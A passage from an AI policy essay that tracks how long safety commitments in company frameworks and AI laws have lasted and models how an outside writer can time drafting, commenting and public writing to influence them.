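Anthropic's pledge did badly on all three. The public would have benefited from a pause but had no part in revising the policy. Nobody had built a business that depended on the pledge, and the main consequence for Anthropic of removing it was criticism. By contrast, the company had already built and staffed its third-level protections by February 2026, and it now promises to maintain or improve them whatever its rivals do.

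The European cases fit too. Developers of general-purpose models had published documents and set up compliance teams by the time the Omnibus passed, while many companies with high-risk systems were still waiting for standards. But a simpler explanation for both contrasts is that the surviving rules were cheaper to follow. A pause could cost an AI company billions, while the Act's bans affected few products on the market. These cases don't show which explanation is right, and both may be.

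Patashnik's theory also suggests that some new clauses will last. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of its Risk Reports. The Trust now has a power it could lose, and the reviewers will have work they want to keep. If either opposes a later attempt to weaken the clause, Anthropic will find it harder to remove than a promise that only the public cares about.

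### How long the provisions lasted

The table shows how long each provision was in force, up to early December 2026. For laws, the count starts when people had to comply.

| Provision | Adopted | Changed | Years in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: no training or deployment without adequate safeguards | September 2023 | Dropped February 2026 | 2.4 |
| Anthropic: tests every three months | September 2023 | Extended to six months, October 2024 | 1.1 |
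| Anthropic: tests for the next safety level defined in advance | September 2023 | Dropped March 2025 | 1.5 |
| Anthropic: a Responsible Scaling Officer to oversee the policy | September 2023 | No | 3.2 so far |
| Anthropic: unredacted Risk Reports for all staff with regular clearance | February 2026 | Cut to at least 200 employees, July 2026 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI: persuasion as a tracked risk | December 2023 | Removed April 2025 | 1.3 |
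| OpenAI: no exception for a rival's release | December 2023 | Exception added April 2025 | 1.3 |
| OpenAI: limit on developing critical-level models | December 2023 | Reworded April 2025 | 3.0 so far |
| US: Biden's executive order on AI | October 2023 | Repealed January 2025 | 1.2 |
| US: agencies' inventories of their AI use | December 2020 | Form changed, duty kept | 6.0 so far |
| EU: bans on certain uses | June 2024 | Extended July 2026 | 1.8 so far |
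| EU: duties for general-purpose models | June 2024 | No | 1.3 so far |
| EU: duties for high-risk uses | June 2024 | Postponed July 2026 | 0 |
| California: publish and follow a framework | September 2025 | No | 0.9 so far |

The eight company provisions were in force for a combined total of about 14 years, during which the companies dropped or weakened six of them. That is 0.42 losses per year in force, or roughly a one in three chance that a given provision is dropped or weakened in any year. The estimate is very rough. The table leaves out many dull clauses that nobody changed, which makes company documents look less stable than they are. It also counts shortening a report's list of readers the same as dropping the pledge entirely.

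The record for public rules is too short for a similar estimate. But legal form alone seems to explain little about how long a rule lasts, since the inventory duty also began with an executive order and has far outlasted Biden's.

### Do disclosure laws make weakening costlier?

California's SB 53 has required the developers it covers to publish a framework and follow it since 1 January 2026. Breaking a published promise can now lead to a fine, whereas before it led mainly to embarrassment. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

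In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, claimed that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the protections against a misaligned model that its own framework required. OpenAI denied it and said the wording was ambiguous. The passage mentions the danger of strong hacking skills "in conjunction with" the ability to act alone for long periods, so OpenAI's reading is possible. Before SB 53, the dispute would have been about the company's reputation rather than whether it had broken the law.

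But the law restricts how a company changes its framework without limiting how far the company can weaken it. Anthropic dropped its pledge less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. Anthropic and OpenAI both keep separate documents for legal compliance, so they can leave their more ambitious promises in voluntary documents, where those promises are easier to withdraw. SB 53 does forbid materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, and that ban may cover some of the voluntary promises too.

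The law could even discourage strong promises, because a company that promises less is less likely to break a promise. However, Anthropic said it made the rewrite because of competition, and there is no direct evidence that SB 53 contributed. The law's capped penalties are also too small to deter a company of Anthropic's size by themselves. The law probably has the most effect on unannounced changes, such as the one Adler spotted, because a company now risks breaking the law if it doesn't disclose a material change.

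These laws matter more because they preserve part of what companies first adopted voluntarily. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Anthropic can rewrite its policy as often as it likes, but California law requires it to have one.

### Discounting the value of a window

Survival rates like these give a rough value for the years in force, the last term in the formula for leverage. If a clause has the same chance *s* of surviving each year, and counts as in force for the whole of the first, its expected time in force over *n* years is

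expected years = 1 + s + s² + … + sⁿ⁻¹

Suppose a company clause has a 65% chance of surviving each year, in line with the rough estimate above, and a clause in a statute has a 95% chance. Over five years, the company clause should last about 2.5 years and the statutory one about 4.5. With no time limit, they should last about 3 and 20 years. So durability matters less to someone who thinks the next five years will decide most of what happens with AI. If a window makes a company's drafters four times as likely as legislators to accept the clause, the company is still the better target over five years, since four times 2.5 is 10, compared with 4.5 for the statute.

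The result changes if the clause matters only in a future emergency. Suppose the writer expects to need it in the fifth year, when the company clause has an 18% chance of still being there and the statutory clause has an 81% chance. Multiplying the company's figure by four raises it to 0.71, which is still slightly below the statute's 0.81.

Even that calculation is probably too favorable to the company clause, because the chance of survival varies from year to year. A company has most reason to remove a demanding promise when keeping it is about to become expensive, which is often when the public most needs it. A writer should therefore use a much lower survival rate for a pause or a limit on development than for a reporting duty, unless someone outside the company can enforce the pause or limit.

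## How should a writer divide effort over time?

A writer who wants to time her effort needs to know which documents are about to change and how much warning she will get. Some openings have a published date, others last all year, and the biggest ones usually come without notice.

### Openings with a date

Comment periods are the easiest to plan for. When a US agency proposes a rule, it usually gives the public 30 to 60 days to respond. Review clauses give more notice because they require someone to review a text on a schedule. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the European Commission to consider every year whether to change the Act's lists of high-risk uses and bans. California's SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. It also requires a state department to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to update the law's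 definitions of the models and companies it covers. But a reviewer can decide to change nothing, and a company can do its review in private.

In October 2026 Anthropic added two policy goals to its Frontier Safety Roadmap. By 15 December it plans to publish a proposal on how governments can support evaluators who work inside AI companies, including who pays them, what they can see and how they stay independent. By 15 January 2027 it plans to publish a framework for controlling the pace of AI development, or explain why it decided not to. The company's reason is that automated AI research could speed up progress faster than safety measures and governance can keep up. Both papers will be advice to governments, not governing documents, but they could still influence legislation because members of the new Congress will be writing AI bills in January.

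The dates can change. Anthropic moved one of its security goals from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could work on something more urgent, and it decided not to set a new data retention goal that it had said it might announce. A writer should treat 15 January as the latest date her argument could be useful, and remember that the paper might be delayed.

Part of the January framework may already be settled. On 30 November, Amodei published "an early outline" of legislation that covers both of the planned papers' subjects. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists details including government authority to block unsafe models and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. It is probably too late to persuade Anthropic to reject speed limits altogether, but there may still be time to explain when the waiting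 period should start or who would check that a company had kept to it.

Public criticism has already identified some of the gaps in the outline. Mowshowitz asks in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* who would audit the risk reports and decide whether they were good enough, and how to stop a reluctant company from gaming them. A writer with an answer should send it before Christmas, because little will change after that if approval inside the company takes two weeks and staff are away for another week.

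In early December it is already late to influence the paper on evaluators. Anthropic plans to base it on its own experience, and the evaluators have the most of that experience. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR has begun to receive employee-like access, and the company is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. An outside writer would probably do better to send her idea to one of these organizations.

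### Openings that last all year

OpenAI accepts comments on its Model Spec at any time. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) lists four regular reasons for updates: public feedback, problems that staff find, changes to other policies, and new products or capabilities. Any OpenAI employee can propose a change, and a group from several departments approves the final text. So a writer who knows any employee there has a way to get a proposal considered.

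The Model Spec usually describes behaviour that OpenAI wants from its models now or within about three months. Even a good idea about how models should behave in 2030 is therefore likely to be too early for the document.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries and used their views to revise its Model Spec. Each person read 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. The researchers then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Spec, and the model agreed with them about 80% of the time. Where the model and the participants disagreed, the researchers drafted changes to the Spec. Internal reviewers adopted some of these, postponed others and rejected the rest.

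OpenAI distinguished clarifications from changes of principle, and warned that rules higher in the Model Spec's hierarchy are less likely to change. The highest rules are the ones users and developers can't override, and they include most of the rules that matter for catastrophic risk. The participants also had better access than most people who fill in a feedback form, because OpenAI had asked for their views and assigned researchers to read them. Even so, OpenAI didn't check the final wording with the participants.

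This experience suggests that a comment should include a specific prompt, the model's answer, the answer it should have given, and the sentence in the document that needs to change. OpenAI's reviewers had to turn thousands of rankings into wording, and a writer can save them that step.

Claude's constitution is open in a similar way. Anthropic published it partly so that people could "provide useful feedback". Lawfare, a website on law and national security, contrasts it with system prompts, the instructions a company gives a model before each conversation. Most companies keep those private, whereas the constitution seems to invite review. Its licence also lets anyone copy and edit the text without permission, so a critic can publish a version marked up with her changes.

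The public version can be out of date. Anthropic promises to update it within 90 days of deploying a model trained on a newer version, even if the deployment is internal. A critic could therefore spend weeks on a sentence that Anthropic has already replaced.

Ordinary readers had their clearest recent success with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. After version 3.0 came out in February 2026, readers pointed to two unclear passages, and Anthropic reworded both within 37 days. One passage described AI doubling the rate of progress, and Anthropic clarified that this meant progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers. The other change made it clearer that the company could pause development even when the policy didn't require it. The readers won clarifications, as often happens in US rulemaking, and Anthropic said that neither change significantly affected the substance.

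### Signs that a document is open

Crises and changes of leadership aren't scheduled, but they can give some warning before a document is rewritten. OpenAI paused research runs in July 2026 and announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. An outsider who treated the pause as a signal had several weeks to prepare text.

A writer can better judge whether drafters might use that text by checking whether they have named themselves, given a date, and asked for outside views.

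| Document, early December 2026 | Named drafter | Stated date | Request for outside views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's constitution | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Many contributors | No | Yes |
| Anthropic's framework on pace | No | 15 January 2027 | Not in the roadmap |
| OpenAI's new Preparedness Framework | No | No | No |
| Trahan's federal AI bill | Yes | Probably early in the new Congress | No formal request, but criticism has changed it |

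When a document names its drafters, a writer knows whom to address and can often find a record of what they think. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists two lead authors and acknowledges external reviewers. One of the two, Carlsmith, described the work and took questions at Yale Law School in March 2026 (*Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, 2026). A writer who has read the talk can respond to his reasons for a passage instead of guessing at them.

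A record of changing the text after criticism is probably a better sign than any of these. A writer could have known from such a record that Trahan's staff were worth contacting, even though they hadn't issued a formal request.

Nobody has tested how well these signs predict changes, and they can mislead. Trump's AI Action Plan had a deadline and a request for comments, yet thousands of the comments had no visible effect. The signs show that someone may read a proposal, but the drafters may have already decided the main question. News coverage is a worse guide, since the Preparedness Framework got plenty of it in August 2026 but has none of the three signs.

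### What people advise about preparing early

The best-known advice on preparation comes from the economist Milton Friedman. In the 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom*, he wrote that only a crisis produces real change, and that what people then do depends on the ideas that are "lying around". He thought his job was to keep alternatives available until politicians needed them.

Friedman's career offers some support. He argued for floating exchange rates in a 1953 essay, and the main currencies began to float in 1973 after the system of fixed rates collapsed. He also opposed military conscription, which the United States ended that same year, but he had served on the presidential commission that recommended ending it, so he had access to policymakers as well as an idea. He proposed school vouchers in 1955 and waited decades to see more than small programmes. People who quote his advice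 usually remember the ideas that politicians adopted, and it's hard to count those that haven't been adopted.

*The Timing of Labour Aimed at Reducing Existential Risk* (2014), by the philosopher Toby Ord, addresses the broader question of when an hour of work is most valuable. One reason to wait is that people working long before a danger arrives can't see its details and may solve the wrong problem, which Ord calls nearsightedness. Other considerations favour starting early. A field's direction is easier to change while the field is small, skills and new recruits keep producing benefits for years, and some work has steps that must be done one after another.

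Ord's argument suggests that a writer should do different jobs at different times. The writer should learn how drafters work and get to know them early, because trust takes time to build and extra hours in the last week can't make up for starting late. Exact definitions should come later, when the writer can see what the models do and which text the drafters are using.

Some people in AI policy have made a checklist from this kind of advice for a "February 2020" moment, when AI would suddenly become the most important issue in politics, as the pandemic did. Each organisation picks the one to three crises it thinks most likely and lists specific tasks for each by asking what it would wish it had already done. It updates the list twice a year. The organisation will probably guess the wrong crisis, but the contacts and policy ideas it prepares can be useful in a different one. Some people reported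 that such planning helped them respond to the Hugging Face incident, though nobody has compared them with people who had no plan.

The checklist also covers the problem of false alarms. A group that declares a crisis too early can damage its own credibility and that of its allies, so people will tend to wait until they are sure, and by then it may be too late.

*The Pre-Positioning Problem*, an essay by the blogger gabsherm, makes the strongest claim for preparation. It argues that the content of crisis laws comes almost entirely from existing proposals and relationships, and from people lawmakers already trust. Two of its main examples are more complicated than they look.

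The first is the US bank rescue of 2008. Treasury staff wrote a contingency plan in April, and a shorter, three-page bill followed in September, after the investment bank Lehman Brothers had failed. The essay treats these as one document when it traces the rescue's terms to a three-page proposal that the Treasury had drafted months before the crash. The House voted down the first full version of the bill, and Congress passed a much longer law in October. The Treasury then used much of the early money to buy shares in banks, which the April plan had listed as an alternative to its main idea of buying mortgage assets. So preparation helped, partly because the staff had worked out more than one option. A writer could do the same by drafting a strong clause and a weaker one she would still accept.

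The other example is a 2022 US law that requires companies running critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks. As gabsherm explains, a government commission had published more than 80 recommendations nine months before the SolarWinds hack became public in December 2020. But Congress took another 15 months to pass the law, so people had time to do much of the work after the hack became public. The commission also included sitting members of Congress, who could put its ideas into bills themselves.

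The essay concedes that the laws in its examples came from relationships inside government. The examples are therefore evidence that preparation works when combined with access, but they don't show that text from an outsider would have had the same effect.

### A simple model

The following model is an illustration. All its inputs except the rough survival rate are guesses, which a writer should replace with her own. It measures results in provision-years. One provision-year is one clause staying in force for one year.

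yearly gain = windows per year × rise in the chance of adoption × mean years in force

Consider a writer who knows a company's drafters and expects one window a year. Without her help, the clause she wants has a 1% chance of adoption. If she spends 60 hours preparing the wording and the case for it, the chance is 4%. Each year the clause has a 70% chance of surviving, close to the rough rate for company documents so far, so it lasts 1 / (1 − 0.7), or about 3.3 years on average. Her yearly gain is

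1 × 0.03 × 3.3 = 0.10 provision-years

That is 0.0017 per hour. Put differently, she has to work about 600 hours for each extra year that a clause is in force.

| Change to the example | Provision-years | Per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.0017 |
| 30% of provisions survive each year | 0.043 | 0.0007 |
| The drafters have only a 50% chance of seeing the text | 0.05 | 0.0008 |
| One window every four years | 0.025 | 0.0004 |
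| A statute, with 95% survival | 0.60 | 0.010 |
| No access | 0 | 0 |

The figure for the statute is probably too high, because a writer will rarely raise the chance of changing a law by three percentage points. If she raised it by half a point, the result would be the same as for the company clause.

A reasonable guess is that a writer gets one chance a year to influence a single company document. Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026, but only two revisions, in October 2024 and February 2026, were major rewrites. Nearly any revision is a chance to get a definition clarified, but bringing back the pause pledge would take a major rewrite, and those have come about twice in three years.

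The model leaves out the way companies copy each other's documents. GovAI counts 11 other companies that have adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's first one, so a clause in an influential document can be worth several times more than the same clause elsewhere. The model also treats every clause as equally valuable, which is clearly false.

An average per hour can mislead a writer deciding when to stop. The first 20 hours might produce a usable page and two of the three points, worth 0.0033 per hour. The next 40 hours of polishing would add one point, worth 0.0008 per hour. If an hour of public writing adds 0.001, she should spend 20 hours on the text and then write for the public.

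### What an hour of public writing would have to add

Public writing is a better use of an hour than preparation when it adds more provision-years. Preparation adds an average of 0.0017 per hour, so an essay that takes 20 hours has to add about 0.033 to match it. If the essay helps to pass a statutory clause that lasts 20 years on average, it has to raise the chance of passage by 0.17 percentage points, or one in 600.

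That is a lot for one essay. In the earlier illustration, the newsletter essay left about 1,200 people still persuaded after ten days, or one American adult in 220,000. If each percentage point of national opinion raises the chance of passage by one point, a generous assumption given how often popular proposals fail, the essay falls short by a factor of more than 350. An article that 400,000 people finished would still fall short by a factor of about 18.

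But a federal law binds every large developer and carries penalties, so one of its clauses could easily be worth several times as much per year as a clause in one company's policy, perhaps even 18 times. The newspaper writer could therefore reasonably choose either kind of work. The newsletter writer should prepare text if she has access. If she has none, preparing text achieves nothing, and she does better to write for the public, even if her effect there is very small.

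This calculation counts only readers who change their minds, but an essay can have other effects. Dean Ball's newsletter probably helped him become the main drafter of the Action Plan, because the right few people read it. That result was rare, so a writer shouldn't plan on it, but it's a reason to write clearly about a subject that drafters will need to understand.

### Why text keeps and persuasion fades

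A drafted clause will be just as clear in a year, but people forget an article they have read and hear other arguments. If half of an article's effect disappears within ten days and the rest has a half-life of one year, about a quarter of the effect remains when a window opens 12 months later. If prepared text loses half its usefulness every two years, 71% of its usefulness remains at that point. This difference is the main reason to prepare text during quiet periods and to publish persuasive articles closer to a decision.

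Storage also reduces the work needed in later years. After spending 60 hours on her text in the first year, the writer in the example might need only 15 hours a year to update it. Over four years, she would work 105 hours and gain about 0.40 provision-years. That is about 0.0038 provision-years per hour, more than double the first-year rate.

The advantage can disappear when the text is technical and goes out of date, as OpenAI's 2023 definition of dangerous autonomy did. If wording loses half its usefulness every six months, a quarter remains after a year, which is no better than the article. If it loses half every three months, about 6% remains after a year. Text about who must be told of an incident, or who can overrule whom, should stay useful much longer than text about a benchmark or an amount of computing. A writer can also lose access, since a contact may leave the team before the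 window opens.

Persuasion has a more lasting effect when someone acts on it before it fades. An article that convinces a legislator three days before a vote can produce a law that stays in force for years, even if the legislator has forgotten the article by the following month. An article can also have a lasting effect by prompting a reader to take a job in a safety team or start a campaign group. A writer who can see a vote coming should therefore publish shortly before it, so that the persuasion has little time to fade.

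### Schedules for three writers

Each of these writers has 300 hours a year, or about six hours a week. The numbers are suggestions based on the model and the earlier evidence, and a writer should change them when her access or audience changes.

| Hours per year | Has access to drafters | Has a large readership | Has neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting people and finding out who drafts what | 40 | 20 | 80 |
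| Preparing and updating text | 100 | 30 | 30 |
| Commenting on dated and standing openings | 40 | 10 | 90 |
| Public writing through the year | 60 | 140 | 70 |
| Held back for windows and votes | 60 | 100 | 30 |

**The writer with access** should prepare several short texts, because the first hours on each are likely to be the most valuable and she can't know which document will open to change. With 100 hours, she could spend 20 on each of four texts and keep 20 for updates. She keeps 60 hours free because drafters who ask for help usually need it within days. If no document has opened by the autumn, she can use the reserve on the text with the nearest known date. In December 2026, that might be a page on how an outsider could verify a waiting period, written for Anthropic's January framework. She should also stay in touch with more than one person at each organisation, in case her contact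 moves.

**The writer with a large readership** achieves most by writing for the public, but she shouldn't spread all of that work evenly over time. Regular articles that explain how AI oversight works give readers information they may retain. She keeps 100 hours for the weeks before a vote or an election, when a temporary rise in attention can still affect the result, and uses some of them to get other outlets to cover the subject. She spends her 30 hours of preparation on one specific demand, so that convinced readers know what to ask their representatives for.

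**The writer with neither** has the hardest choice, because the text she prepares has no effect until somebody reads it. She should look for a reader before she writes most of it. Suppose 60 hours of comments, meetings and small pieces of useful research give her a 25% chance of finding a contact who will read her work for three years. If she writes the 60-hour text only after finding that contact, and then updates it for 15 hours a year, she can expect to gain 0.075 provision-years for about 83 hours of work, or 0.0009 per hour. If she writes the text first, she can expect the same gain for about 128 hours, or 0.0006 per hour.

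Dated and standing openings are her best way to reach drafters, since they don't require an introduction. A comment that identifies a real ambiguity, like those readers found in Anthropic's policy, is useful to a drafter even from a stranger, and it gives the drafter a reason to open her next message. She could also write for an organisation that already has access, though the result would carry its name. If she has made no contact after a year of this, she should shift time to public writing or to a smaller document, such as a state bill with few people working on it.

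### How timing goes wrong

**Chasing the news.** A writer who spends 20 hours on each of ten AI incidents in a year uses 200 hours, though only one of the incidents may lead to a rewrite. Her articles also appear when everyone else is writing about the same thing. In the model, sending a text she has already finished works better. If there is a 10% chance that an incident has opened a document to change, this might take three hours and yields 0.0033 provision-years per hour, while starting a new 60-hour text yields less than 0.0002. With text ready, she can act on a weak signal, but not every week, because contacts who receive an urgent memo after every incident will stop reading them.

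Drafters usually make the main choices long before a public deadline. IFP's database of comments, for example, probably came too late for the first draft of the Action Plan. A writer who has missed the early stage should ask for a smaller change, such as a clearer definition or a later review date, or save the larger proposal for the next document. Once Anthropic's January paper is out, for instance, the next people who could use an argument about the pace of AI will be the legislators who read the paper.

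Drafters receive the most advice when everyone can see that a document is open to change. If a small team can read 20 memos and 200 arrive, a stranger's memo might have a one in ten chance of being read. Industry also has more people to send, and gabsherm puts the number of registered federal AI lobbyists at more than 3,500. The Mercatus Center's study of agencies found that repeating a popular point adds little. A writer should look for an important clause that few others will read closely. In the FRONTIER Act, that could be the definition of acceptable safeguards.

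**Recognizing policy windows only in hindsight.** In autumn 2026, some people in AI policy thought it was time to push for major laws, especially after OpenAI halted training. Others expected a larger shock and wanted to save their effort for it. Both views were reasonable, and history doesn't show which was right, because crises develop at different speeds. The stock market crashed in October 1929, but the New Deal began only in 1933.

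A writer can use the same text now and again later, so she can send it before deciding which view is right. She still has to decide how many of her reserved hours to spend. A sensible rule is to spend them when a particular document shows signs of being open to change, whether or not the wider political moment feels historic.

She can also test whether she can tell when a document is open to change. Every three months she could list ten documents, write down the chance that each will change in the next three months, and note which ones she thinks are open to outside argument. After a year she will have 40 predictions. If the documents she called open changed no more often than the others, the signs she relies on aren't working, and she should follow published dates instead. A document can change without its drafters having listened to anyone, so she should record separately whether any outsider's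 wording or objection made a difference.
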